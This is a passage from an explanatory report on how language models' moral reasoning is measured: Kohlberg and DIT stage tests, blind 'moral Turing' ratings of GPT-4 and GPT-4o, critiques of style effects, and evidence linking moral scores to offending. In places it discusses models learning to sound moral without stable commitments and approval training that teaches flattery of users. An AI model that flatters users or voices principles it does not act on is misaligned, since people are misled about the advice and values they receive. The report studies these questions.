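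The older models probably did not. The same three scores, averaged over all the languages in Khandelwal's study, add up to only about 89 for both ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat. The other 11 points presumably went to meaningless and anti-establishment items, though some might reflect faulty answers. The original DIT disqualifies anyone who gives more than about 13% of their points to meaningless items alone. The averages include languages in which the models did no better than chance, so the models may well have done better in English.

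#### Test items in the training data

The Heinz story is famous, so it is probably in a model's training data. The full text of the original DIT is harder to find, since Tanmay and colleagues had to buy it from the University of Alabama.

A model that has read essays about Heinz has had roughly the same preparation as a philosophy student, but one that has read the scoring rules could pick the items that earn points. Students who tried to look good on the DIT in 1975 could not do that.

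Tanmay and colleagues wrote their four new stories to get round this problem, because no model could have read them. They don't give separate averages for old and new stories, but Khandelwal's table makes it possible to calculate them for three models in English:

| Model | Five DIT stories | Four new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| ChatGPT | 39.6 | 58.7 |
| Llama2-Chat | 38.4 | 62.0 |
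| Random ranking | 28.3 | 33.3 |

Memorised answers are not the main reason for these scores. Models relying on memory should have done worse on the new stories, but GPT-4 did about equally well on both sets, and the other two models did much better on the new one, even allowing for the higher score from random ranking.

However, the new stories may be easier. One of the items about Timmy is whether he should "act according to his conscience and moral values of loyalty towards a friend". This is much plainer than the fragments that Rest and colleagues wrote, and it is easy to recognize as a statement about values. Tanmay and colleagues also assigned each new item to a stage themselves, without testing the items on people. Memory could therefore have raised scores somewhat on the old stories, while easier items raised them by a similar amount on the new ones. The new stories are now public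 too, so they can't serve as unseen material for later models.

### Answers in the models' own words

In a production test, the model writes its own answers rather than recognising items it is given. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 13 models respond to six well-known dilemmas, including Heinz, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat and a broken promise. They used three kinds of prompt: a plain question, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to a stage.

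| Stage | Models' answers | "Typical human" figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

86% of the answers were at Stages 5 and 6. Every model averaged between 5.00 and 6.00, including Ministral 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. Asking the models to answer as a philosopher raised the average from 5.20 to 5.61, but the difference between prompts was not statistically significant.

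The share of answers at Stages 5 and 6 may be even higher than 86%. A chart in the appendix shows Stage 4 answers from only two models, at about 11% each, and almost no answers below Stage 4. That would put around 98% of all answers at Stages 5 and 6. Kasat and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

DeepSeek-R1, one of the 13 models, averaged 5.33. That score alone would suggest a moral philosopher, whereas its DIT result alone would suggest a conventional reasoner or a poor test-taker. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different dilemmas and perhaps different versions of the model. But Rest and colleagues found that people look more advanced when they choose reasons than when they compose them, and R1 shows the reverse. This may be because a model trained to write can produce moral arguments before it understands them.

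#### Models as graders

Kasat and colleagues found that three graders, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, gave average stages between 5.35 and 5.47. The graders are similar, but they could all be making the same mistake, and Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that no human scored the answers. Even trained scorers find it hard to tell Stage 4 from Stage 5, and a grader that gives credit for words like "dignity" and "rights" will tend to score Stage 4 answers as Stage 5.

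Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, asked 14 models to play a teacher and respond to 88 dilemmas from school and university life, such as conflicts between loyalty to a colleague and the school's norms. Nine human experts voted on which of Kohlberg's three levels each answer belonged to. Jiang and colleagues found that the models excelled at abstract moral reasoning but had trouble with emotionally complex situations, and that models built for reasoning scored higher than the rest.

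High scores therefore don't depend entirely on having a model as the grader. These dilemmas were also new, although Jiang and colleagues wrote them with a language model's help, which might have made them easier for other models. The experts had to distinguish Stages 5 and 6 from Stage 4, but not from each other.

### "Moral ventriloquism"

Kasat and colleagues propose that post-training teaches models how mature moral reasoning sounds without giving them what such reasoning normally develops from, which they call moral ventriloquism. Raters like answers that mention human rights, universal principles and avoiding harm, so a model can learn to give such answers to any dilemma, whether or not those principles affect its decisions.

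*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes an argument by Haas and colleagues that tests of moral output face a "facsimile problem", because a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

The hypothesis is plausible and would explain R1's results rather well, but Kasat and colleagues' evidence for it is weaker than their summary suggests. They rely on four observations: models score far above people, they score the same on every dilemma, some make choices that don't fit the reasons they give, and their scores don't follow the path of human development.

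#### The comparison with people

Kasat and colleagues did not test any people. Their "typical human" percentages are round numbers marked as approximate, with no sample, age range or scoring method given. They cite the 2018 Moral Machine experiment as a source for their human baseline. In that experiment, people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. It recorded their choices but not their reasons, so it can't show how many people reason at Stage 4.

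The figures for how far the models differ from people are also inconsistent. Kasat and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. One caption gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 across models, but another puts every model above 0.60, with a mean of 0.71, so they can't both be right. The divergence between the two columns of percentages in the table above is about 0.36, though a figure for all answers pooled together can be lower than the mean over separate models.

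The models probably do score higher than most adults, since few adults reach Stages 5 and 6 in interviews. But most adults in an interview answer without preparation, while the models wrote essays of roughly 200 to 400 words. A fairer comparison would be with graduate students who had time to write.

#### Consistency across dilemmas

The average stage was 5.61 on the trolley problem and 5.28 on the dilemma about stolen food, with the other four in between. Kasat and colleagues describe this as "near-robotic" and argue that a system which gives the same output for different problems isn't reasoning about them. They support this with intraclass correlations above 0.90 for every model, a statistic that should be high when a test ranks its subjects in the same order each time. (One of their own captions mentions a "notably low" value for DeepSeek V3.1.)

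Almost all the models' answers are at the top two stages, which leaves little room for scores to vary. Uniform scores therefore don't show that models ignore the details of a problem, just as an adult's full marks on a primary-school arithmetic test don't show that she didn't read the questions. Testing whether models respond to those details would require a scale on which they don't all score near the maximum.

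The models' recommendations varied with the details of the dilemma. Nearly all of the models recommended breaking a rule in the trolley, stolen-food and broken-promise dilemmas, and nearly all recommended following the rule in the dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth. They were divided over the Heinz and lifeboat dilemmas. Despite these differences, their answers were similar in stage, which is a very coarse summary of an answer.

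#### Choices that don't fit the reasons

Kasat and colleagues consider "moral decoupling" their most direct evidence. Some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons but made choices coded in the study as Stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for R1 and the largest Qwen model. For most models, reasons and choices were broadly consistent.

Captions in the appendix show that Kasat and colleagues expected a post-conventional reasoner to break rules and treated rule-following as a sign of a lower stage. In Kohlberg's scheme, though, a person can have a high-stage reason for either verdict. Suppose a model says that the doctor should tell the truth because patients have a right to decide about their own lives. That is a good Stage 5 reason for the choice, but this coding treats the choice as Stage 4. The difference between the two stages doesn't show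 that the model argued for one action and chose another, which would be a cause for concern.

So the study can't show how many of the mismatches are real. An easy check would be to show people each model's reasons without the verdict and ask which verdict the reasons support. If people often guessed wrong for Llama 4 Scout and seldom for R1, that would be good evidence of decoupling. Kasat and colleagues suggest a related test for future work, using dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the right action.

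#### Must real reasoning climb through the stages?

Kasat and colleagues assume that if models really developed moral reasoning, larger models would reach higher stages than smaller ones, and models would move towards the human pattern, in which Stage 4 is most common. They found that stage was only weakly related to size, and even the smallest models were at Stage 5.

Developers train each language model separately, on text written mostly by adults, so a large model is not a later stage of a small one. Children start at Stage 1 partly because adults can punish them and because they have met few other kinds of reason. A model's training text includes moral philosophy alongside children's arguments, so there's no obvious reason why the model should first pass through a period of reasoning from fear of punishment. A model that skips this stage may still understand moral reasoning, just as an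 adult who learns chess from books may understand the game without ever having played the way a child does.

If any reasoner has to move up through the stages, researchers could look for that progression in a single model by saving copies at intervals during training and testing each one. They could also test the model just before and just after post-training to measure how much of the high-stage language post-training adds. All 13 of Kasat's models had already been through some form of post-training.

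Kasat and colleagues offer one partial control, a Qwen model adapted for programming. They say that it had less post-training on moral questions than general-purpose models and that this lowered its stage scores. Its moral vocabulary was sparser, but its average in their table is 5.33, the same as R1's and higher than the 5.00 of the general-purpose Qwen model closest to it in size. If anything, this suggests that a model can reach Stage 5 without much moral post-training, perhaps just by learning from ordinary text.

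They also admit that their argument may be circular. Kohlberg's highest stages and the aims of post-training are both about rights, fairness and universal principles, so a well-trained model would score highly whether its reasoning was real or imitated. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as evidence of good reasoning, but the score can't be evidence of ventriloquism either.

### Finding the moral issue

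Both kinds of stage test make it very easy to notice that something in a situation matters morally. They present a situation already labeled as a dilemma, in a paragraph with few irrelevant details, and the DIT also lists the considerations to weigh. In ordinary life, people often have to notice moral issues for themselves.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested language models on new scenarios that mixed morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Several models did significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant facts. Kilov and colleagues conclude that current tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning, because those tests don't require models to find the relevant facts themselves.

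*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes sceptical evaluations of this kind and cites work in which judges rated models' moral reasoning at a human level or better under favourable conditions. The two results are compatible, since a model could argue very well about a moral problem once someone has pointed it out and still overlook the same problem in a long email about something else. A stage test would measure only how well the model argues.

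## Blind ratings of moral answers by GPT-4 and by people

Stage tests rely on Kohlberg's theory of which moral reasons are better, so anyone who rejects the theory can reject the score. Some researchers avoid relying on such a theory by showing ordinary people two moral answers and asking which is better, without mentioning that a computer wrote one of them. Raters preferred GPT-4's answers in a 2024 test of this kind, and those of its successor, GPT-4o, in a 2025 test. OpenAI has since replaced both models. The raters saw only short pieces of writing, so it is less clear what the tests measured.

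### A Turing test for morality

In the test the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, a judge questions a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 2000, the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a version in which the conversation is about morality. They also pointed out that a machine could fail this version by giving noticeably better answers than a person, because the judge would then recognize it as the machine.

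They therefore suggested a second version, the comparative Moral Turing Test, in which the judge decides which set of answers is more moral. The machine passes if the judge rates its answers at least as moral as the person's.

In the comparative test, a machine passes if the judge prefers its answers, even if the judge has poor moral judgment. There is no correct answer to check the judge's preference against, whereas Turing's judge can be wrong about which speaker is the machine. The result also depends on whose answers the machine's are compared with. A machine that gives mediocre advice would beat a bully but might lose to a good hospice nurse.

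### GPT-4 and the best of 68 students

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) believe they were the first to run either test systematically, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. Eyal Aharoni had also led the 2012 study in which prisoners sorted moral from conventional wrongs, and the team took ten acts from that line of research. Five cause harm, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five only break a custom, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant.

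The human answers came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who explained in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong. Two trained raters then picked the best answer for each act. The answer had to be at least 150 characters long and give a moral reason. The raters also considered its quality and how much they agreed with it.

Aharoni and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question but told it to be direct and stay under 600 characters, because its earlier answers had been much longer than the students'. They used its first answer to each question under these instructions. They corrected grammar in both sets of answers and cut phrases like "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

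This procedure favoured the students, since the team chose the best student answers and did not select among GPT-4's. But the students were writing a few sentences for a study and may not have tried very hard.

The chosen student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man" and took money from someone "hard-working", a detail that isn't in the robbery scenario. GPT-4 called the act "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". A scorer using Kohlberg's stages would probably put GPT-4's answer higher because it appeals to a right. The student paid more attention to the victim's experience, pointing out that the robbery affected him immensely even if no shot was fired.

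#### The raters

The raters were American adults, recruited online to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. There are 299 raters in the abstract but 286 in the analysis. The difference seems to be the 13 people who finished the survey but failed an attention or comprehension check.

For each pair of answers, the raters responded to ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more. They could choose either answer or say they had no preference. Afterwards they guessed who had written the answers, most often naming undergraduates. Only seven people suggested a computer, so very few can have marked GPT-4's answers down because a computer wrote them.

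A rater's score on each question runs from −10, for choosing GPT-4's answer in all ten pairs, to +10, for choosing the student's answer in all ten. The last column below converts the average score into choices out of ten, assuming the rater chose one of the two answers in every pair.

| Question | Average score | GPT-4 to students |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | −2.96 | 6.5 to 3.5 |
| More rational | −2.40 | 6.2 to 3.8 |
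| Agree with more | −2.10 | 6.1 to 3.9 |
| More trustworthy | −1.54 | 5.8 to 4.2 |
| More virtuous | −1.17 | 5.6 to 4.4 |
| Fairer | −1.12 | 5.6 to 4.4 |
| Better person | −1.08 | 5.5 to 4.5 |
| More compassionate | +0.01 | 5.0 to 5.0 |

The other two questions, about bias and emotion, showed no significant difference either.

#### How strong was the preference?

The median rater's score, averaged over all ten questions, was −1.40, equivalent to choosing GPT-4 in 5.7 pairs out of ten and the student in 4.3. This is a modest lead for GPT-4, yet Aharoni and colleagues report an effect size of r = −0.64, which they describe as large.

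Both figures are right, but they measure different things. This r comes from dividing the test statistic by the square root of the number of raters:

r = −10.88 ÷ √286 ≈ −0.64

The statistic r comes from a test that ranks the raters' scores, so it mainly reflects how consistently they favour the same side. If every rater had scored −0.1, r would have been −1, even though each rater's preference would have been very slight. Most people in the study favoured GPT-4, though most of that group did so only slightly.

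Raters varied a good deal. On virtue, the standard deviation was 2.36, twice GPT-4's average lead. If the scores were roughly normal, about a quarter of the raters judged the students more virtuous overall.

All 286 people also read the same ten pairs. Recruiting a thousand more would have given a better estimate of how Americans rate these 20 short texts, but would have shown little about how GPT-4 would do on other acts or against other students. The same problem came up with chatbots that took the DIT-2 ten times.

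#### Did clever writing look virtuous?

GPT-4's lead was more than twice as large on intelligence as on virtue. The ten ratings also tended to correlate (internal consistency of .82), so a rater who found GPT-4 more intelligent than the students was likely to find it more virtuous too. We would expect this pattern if people noticed that one answer was better written and gave its writer some credit for character, but also if the better-written answers really did contain better moral reasons.

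Shared politics could also have raised GPT-4's ratings. Aharoni and colleagues describe their raters as slightly more liberal than conservative, and cite earlier work that found a left-libertarian orientation in ChatGPT. People may think a writer is wiser when they share the writer's politics, just as liberal answers seem to score higher on the DIT.

#### The comparison with psychopaths

Aharoni and colleagues compare GPT-4 with psychopaths. They point out that GPT-4 did well on intelligence and rationality but not on emotion or compassion, and that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral from conventional wrongs.

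The ratings don't fit well with the comparison between GPT-4 and a person who knows the rules but doesn't care about the victim. GPT-4's answers tied with the students' answers on compassion, even though the team had picked the students' answers for their quality. If GPT-4 had sounded like such a person, its answers should have scored lower on compassion.

A proper comparison would need moral explanations from psychopathic offenders, rated blind in the same way. The 2012 study didn't collect any, because the prisoners only sorted acts. If raters found psychopathic offenders' answers as virtuous as those of other prisoners, that would be good evidence that people can't judge character from a few sentences.

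### Picking out the computer

After rating the answers, the raters learned that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and they went through the pairs again to say which one. On average they got about 71% of the pairs right, and 80% of them were right more than half the time. Aharoni and colleagues had predicted that people would do no better than chance. Accuracy ranged from 82% for the story about trying on a shirt in a shop to 58% for the one about setting a fire.

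GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test and failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest it may have failed because people could tell its answers were better, which is the problem Allen and colleagues had foreseen.

The paper's data give some reason to doubt that people recognized GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. Raters preferred GPT-4 more strongly on the harmful acts than on the breaches of custom. The medians are presumably −0.90 and −0.40 on a scale from −5 to +5, though the paper prints them without decimal points. If people had relied on quality, they should have identified GPT-4 more often on the harmful acts. Instead, they were correct slightly less often on those, about 70% of the time compared with 73% for the breaches of custom.

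The raters mostly mentioned more superficial clues. About 70% said the answers differed in word choice, and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, a quarter more than the students' 324. But people don't always know which clues they relied on, and the raters gave these reasons only after learning that a computer was involved.

### GPT-4o and a newspaper ethicist

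*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times*. This was a harder test than a comparison with a few sentences written by a first-year student.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than an expert's, with no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American mentions another study in which people valued advice from GPT-4 and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah about equally.

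An answer can be more convincing than an ethicist's without showing more knowledge of ethics, and lay raters are not well placed to tell the difference. Patients might prefer a doctor who explains things warmly to one who diagnoses more accurately, but a hospital can check later which diagnosis was right. No one can check a moral answer this way. A good columnist may also tell readers something they would rather not hear, or leave an open question unresolved, and some raters will mark the answer down for either.

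A columnist also has to entertain readers, while a chatbot only has to answer the question. Appiah's published columns may well have been in GPT-4o's training data. This wouldn't make its advice worse, but it would mean that the comparison was partly between Appiah and a model trained on his work.

Text analysis showed that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than the expert. The Decoder notes that this could partly explain the higher ratings.

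### Style and content

Warren, Nichols and colleagues (2025) replied to the GPT-4 study in the same journal with *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. They argue, as their title indicates, that raters were responding to GPT-4's style. Aharoni and his co-author Eddy Nahmias published an answer alongside the critique. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) summarise the critique as the claim that specialised language and advanced psycholinguistic features predispose people to see a machine as morally superior.

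They also cite both the critique and the reply to it in support of the view that linguistic cues shape these ratings more than the quality of the reasoning does. The two sides may therefore disagree less than their papers suggest. The original study had already acknowledged that style and content are hard to separate, and it recommended repeating the experiment with answers of equal length, or even with drawings instead of words.

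#### Where style ends

The wording of a moral answer is often part of the reason it gives. The student who described the victim as "hard-working" may only have been adding detail, but the word suggests that robbing a lazy man would be less bad. GPT-4's phrase about a right to safety has no such implication. A change of wording is purely stylistic if the reason still implies the same things about other cases. Replacing "violation of personal autonomy" with "nobody should be able to force him" is therefore stylistic, but deleting "hard-working" changes the content of the answer.

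The cleanest experiment would vary the reasons and the style separately. Researchers would write up GPT-4's reasons and the students' reasons in both styles, giving four answers to each question. Raters should prefer GPT-4's reasons in either style if the reasons matter, but if the style matters, they should prefer the polished answers, whoever thought of the reasons.

#### Adding typing errors to a model's answers

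In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) did part of this experiment. They gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Both models are older than GPT-4, so the study is weak evidence of what models could do when the study came out in August 2026.

Some scenarios had no moral content, and the rest were either impersonal dilemmas, like the trolley switch, or personal ones, like the footbridge. Each person or model answered yes or no and gave a reason. New participants then said whether they agreed with the answer and with the reason, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written them. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

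People correctly identified whether an answer came from a person or the model 64% of the time with davinci-002 and 71% of the time with davinci-003. The newer model was easier to identify partly because its answers were more pedantic. They often repeated the wording of the question, and the word "appropriate" was a strong clue. When asked about leaving an injured man by the road to protect a car's leather upholstery, the model explained at some length that human life matters more than material possessions.

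Garcia and colleagues next had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to be shorter and to include typing errors, so that they roughly matched the human answers in length and number of errors. Raters then had more trouble identifying the model. Their accuracy on the personal dilemmas was below 60%, though still above chance. On those dilemmas, they agreed about equally with the model's answers and the human ones, whereas they had preferred the models' answers before the rewriting. Garcia and colleagues infer that linguistic quality probably influences how acceptable a moral judgment seems.

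The evidence for that is weak. The earlier preference for the models on personal dilemmas was statistically significant only for davinci-003, but the rewritten answers came from davinci-002, so there may have been hardly any preference for the rewriting to remove. GPT-3.5 might also have dropped some reasons while shortening the answers, which would have changed their content as well as their length.

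The length of the original answers, their typing errors and their use of the first person all affected whether people thought a human had written them, but none had a significant effect on whether people agreed with them. This is evidence that style doesn't decide everything, and it makes length alone a less likely explanation for GPT-4's success with Aharoni's raters. These are only the crudest features of style, though, so a more polished tone or a larger moral vocabulary could still have an effect.

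#### Agreeing with the verdict

An answer's conclusion may affect agreement more than its wording. Garcia and colleagues measured agreement by averaging raters' responses to the yes-or-no answer and to the reason given for it. On the personal dilemmas, davinci-003 endorsed sacrificing one person for several less often than people did. The raters often objected to such sacrifices themselves, and words like "lives" and "save", which tend to appear in arguments for them, predicted disagreement. Much of davinci-003's lead on these dilemmas could therefore come from answering "no" more often.

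In principle, a stage test avoids this problem because the verdict doesn't affect the score. Blind raters do take the verdict into account. Aharoni's raters said directly which answer they agreed with, and GPT-4 did better on that question than on the questions about virtue, fairness or trustworthiness.

A study could easily separate raters' opinion of an argument from their agreement with its verdict by comparing only answers that reach the same verdict. Raters could also compare a good argument for a verdict they reject with a poor argument for one they accept, which would show how much they care about the argument.

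### Who people think is speaking

In Garcia's study, people agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, even where they preferred the answers that actually came from one.

| Kind of scenario | By the real source, people agreed more with | By the source they guessed, people agreed more with |
|---|---|---|
| No moral content | Humans | Supposed humans |
| Impersonal dilemma | Neither | Supposed humans |
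| Personal dilemma | The models | Supposed humans |

On the personal dilemmas, some people must have liked a model's answer and credited it to a human. Garcia and colleagues describe this as denying that the models wrote material people value. They call the general pattern an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favour their own group over machines.

But the raters made their own guesses about who wrote each answer, so disliking an answer could also have led them to attribute it to a machine. Garcia and colleagues mention that people may expect an AI to count lives, and may therefore attribute answers that do so to an AI.

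To test whether people's beliefs about who wrote a reply change their ratings, researchers have to control those beliefs. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* describes nine experiments, with more than 6,000 participants, in which language models wrote all the replies. People found the same replies more supportive and caring when they were attributed to a human than to an AI. These experiments were about emotional support, so the size of the effect may be different for moral judgments.

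A blind test removes this prejudice, which makes the comparison of texts fairer. It also hides information that people might reasonably want to use. If a friend says "I would have been frightened too", you learn something about the friend. A reader who knows that a chatbot wrote the sentence may be right to give it less weight.

### Seeming moral

Other researchers study the impression of morality directly. Zhang, a communication researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University quoted in PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, wanted to know how people decide whether an AI is morally capable. Zhang was interested in whether the system "appears to reason, care, and communicate appropriately", as well as in whether its answer is correct. Concepts in this work include perceived moral agency, the belief that something can make intentional, deliberate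 moral choices.

In a survey by Liew and colleagues, 758 people read moral dilemmas relevant to young adults and imagined asking a chatbot for advice. Those who found the chatbot lifelike and humanlike tended to think it acted on its own intentions, and those who thought it had intentions tended to think it could tell right from wrong. People who found it likeable or intelligent also rated it as more moral, whether or not they thought it had intentions of its own.

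That last result fits the pattern in Aharoni's ratings, where GPT-4 did best on intelligence and fairly well on virtue. If people generally take cleverness as a sign of moral ability, a model's moral reputation could improve when it gets better at anything that looks clever.

The survey can't establish this, however, because all the answers came from one questionnaire, and a person enthusiastic about chatbots may rate them highly on everything. The respondents also only imagined the advice, so their answers reflect their general opinions of chatbots more than reactions to particular words.

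### What raters' approval measures

Raters' approval is some evidence of a model's moral knowledge. GPT-4's answers could hardly have been rated above people's if they had defended the robber or given reasons that made no sense to the raters. Doing well required knowledge of which reasons most Americans would accept for condemning ten fairly simple acts. As in the stage tests, GPT-4 didn't have to identify the moral problem itself.

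Approval also measures, almost by definition, how articulate a respondent is about morality. On this measure, GPT-4 did better than the selected students, and GPT-4o did better than an experienced columnist. Newer models would probably do better still.

Blind ratings of short answers are a poor measure of values. Aharoni's raters judged that GPT-4's answers came from a slightly better person than the human answers did, but they read only about 400 characters at a time. A psychologist assessing a prisoner's character would at least read the prisoner's file too.

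A related worry for Aharoni and colleagues is that people will accept bad moral advice because it is convincing. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as talk that aims to persuade without any regard for the truth. However, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, report that users' deference has limits.

#### Training on approval

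Post-training makes the problem worse, because it has already rewarded the model for answers that rate well. A blind test asks a new group of people for much the same ratings. A high score therefore shows that the training worked, which it would do whether the model had acquired good values or had only learned what raters like. (Training on approval can also teach a model to flatter its users.)

A simple calculation shows how approval and quality can come apart. Suppose an answer's rating is the sum of two independent things: how good its reasons are, and how good they sound. Suppose also that answers vary twice as much in how they sound, with a standard deviation of 2 against 1 for the quality of the reasons. If developers reward the answers with the highest ratings, the share of the improvement that comes from better reasons is, for normally distributed qualities:

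1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 1/5

The other four fifths of the improvement comes from sounding better. New raters who add up the same two things would see the whole improvement, but their ratings wouldn't show how much came from each. No one knows the real proportions. Better reasoning would account for a larger share if raters had time to examine the reasons, and a smaller share if a model can improve its phrasing more easily than its reasoning, which seems likely for a system that learned from text.

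The blind ratings can't confirm the moral ventriloquism that Kasat and colleagues suspect, since a model with excellent values would also have received higher ratings than people. They are weak evidence for or against it, because almost any well-trained model should do well.

Researchers, like raters, use human opinion as the standard. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the papers focus mainly on whether models match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios. A model that has learned to predict those judgments will also do well on these evaluations, regardless of how it uses its predictions.

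Ratings would be more informative if they covered behavior that the model had been given no indication would be rated. For a language model, the closest equivalent to a prisoner's file would be the record of a long task in which it had a chance to mislead someone. Raters could read that record instead of a paragraph about robbery and judge how the model behaved.

<!-- Note for the editor, not part of the section: the researcher's question about S3 (whether the tool's "not to be used" refusal of the nature.com copy covers the whole article) is still open. This section relies heavily on S3, so please settle that before publishing. -->

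## Whether moral test scores go with conduct

If stage scores reflect values, people who score higher should behave better. Researchers have looked for this link mostly by studying crime. Young offenders score well below other young people. Among offenders, though, scores are only weakly related to whether someone gets a new criminal record, and programmes that raise young offenders' scores have not clearly reduced their reoffending.

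### Young offenders and their peers

The standard early review, *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* by the psychologist Augusto Blasi (1980), covered research on delinquency, honesty, altruism and conformity. Overall the studies seemed to support a link between reasoning and action, but Blasi thought the support needed qualifying in each area.

Ten of the 15 delinquency studies Blasi selected found that delinquents reasoned at a lower stage than other young people. The type of test seemed to matter, since nine of the 11 studies that used production tests found a difference and none of the three that used recognition tests did.

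One explanation is that delinquents, like the psychopathic women tested in 1951, may recognise a decent reason on a list but not think of it themselves. A reason that a boy recognises only when he is shown it is unlikely to stop him from stealing a car. On this view, production tests are more closely related to conduct because they measure which reasons occur to a person unprompted.

A 2006 meta-analysis of 50 studies compared 2,316 delinquents with 2,498 other young people. On average, the delinquents scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on moral reasoning tests, with a margin of error of about 0.13. If scores are normally distributed, the average delinquent scores below about 78% of non-delinquents, but a randomly chosen delinquent still outscores a randomly chosen non-delinquent about 30% of the time.

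*Razonamiento moral en adolescentes infractores* (2018), a later meta-analysis of 72 studies, found a correlation of −.336 between moral reasoning and officially recorded delinquency. This is equivalent to a gap of about 0.71 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, which agrees well with the earlier result.

The gap varied a good deal with who took the test and how:

| Studies in the 2006 meta-analysis | Gap, in standard deviations |
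|---|---|
| Delinquents with low intelligence | 0.96 |
| Delinquents with average intelligence | 0.50 |
| Mostly in institutions | 0.82 |
| Mostly not in institutions | 0.52 |
| Production tests | 0.86 |
| Recognition tests | 0.60 |
| Scorers who knew which group a person was in | 0.92 |
| Scorers who did not | 0.78 |

Intelligence explains part of the gap, but half a standard deviation remains when the delinquents are of average intelligence. The last two rows suggest that people scoring production tests rate a boy's answers as less mature when they know he is an offender. This bias can't affect forms scored by computer.

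### Why psychopathy can add little

Psychopathic offenders can score about as well as other offenders and still well below people with no record, as the earlier comparisons suggested. Whatever lowers the scores would then have to be something that offenders share. Low intelligence and poor schooling are obvious candidates, and so is life in an institution. In the 2006 meta-analysis, the gap was 0.71 for delinquents who had been locked up for six months or less and 1.34 for those who had been locked up for at least 18 months. (Four fifths of the studies gave no usable figure for time served, so this comparison rests on few of them.)

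Institutions may hold back moral reasoning, since inmates make few decisions and spend their days with other offenders. Kohlberg and two colleagues found in 1972 that prisoners reasoned at lower stages about dilemmas set in prison than about the standard ones. But courts give longer sentences for worse crimes. They may even be more likely to lock up a boy who explains himself badly, and low scores would then be linked to custody even if poor moral reasoning had caused no crime.

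The same meta-analysis seems to contradict the idea that psychopathy adds little. The average gap was 1.16 in studies that included psychopathic delinquents and 0.72 in the rest, and this difference remained after controlling for institutions, intelligence, age and type of test.

However, this compares one set of studies with another, which is weaker evidence than comparing boys in the same study. One of the studies with psychopathic boys was Campagna and Harter's, whose gap of 2.45 was so extreme that the meta-analysis entered it as 1.56. The rule for sorting studies also required a diagnosis with an early version of the psychopathy checklist, which dates from 1980, but two of the studies the meta-analysis cites as examples of psychopathic samples are from 1975. Lee and Prentice compared psychopathic delinquents directly with other delinquents and found no significant difference.

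Psychopathy may well lower scores somewhat in adolescents. The offender samples described earlier, most of them adults, give little sign of it.

Some delinquents can also reason at a higher stage than they usually do. In 1984, Hains had delinquents and non-delinquents answer once as themselves and once as if they were policemen. Both groups scored significantly higher as policemen. The right-wing students raised their scores in much the same way by answering as radicals, but the delinquent boys were supposed to be developmentally delayed. Their ordinary scores must partly reflect which reasons they were inclined to use.

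In a 1980 study by Petronio, delinquents who returned to court within two years of being put on probation had higher moral reasoning scores than those who did not. Petronio suggested that repeat offenders might appeal to higher moral standards to make their own behaviour look less bad. This is one study, and most of the evidence shows the opposite pattern. The suggestion is still reasonable, because a person who can argue that life comes before property can also argue that a rich shopkeeper deserved to be robbed.

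### Predicting who reoffends

Delinquents and schoolboys differ in more than moral reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate its relationship to offending. A better test is to see whether offenders with higher moral reasoning scores reoffend less.

Van Vugt and colleagues (2011) pooled 19 studies of this kind, with 15,992 offenders, in *Moral development and recidivism*. Offenders with more mature moral development tended to reoffend less, and moral cognition (r = .20) predicted reoffending better than moral emotion (r = .11). But the size of the link depended heavily on how researchers measured moral development and reoffending.

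The table below converts some of the correlations into reoffending rates for the lower-scoring and higher-scoring halves of the offenders. The rates are calculated as if half of all the offenders reoffended and each correlation were between which half an offender scored in and whether they reoffended.

| Studies that used | Correlation | Lower-scoring half who reoffend | Higher-scoring half who reoffend |
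|---|---|---|---|
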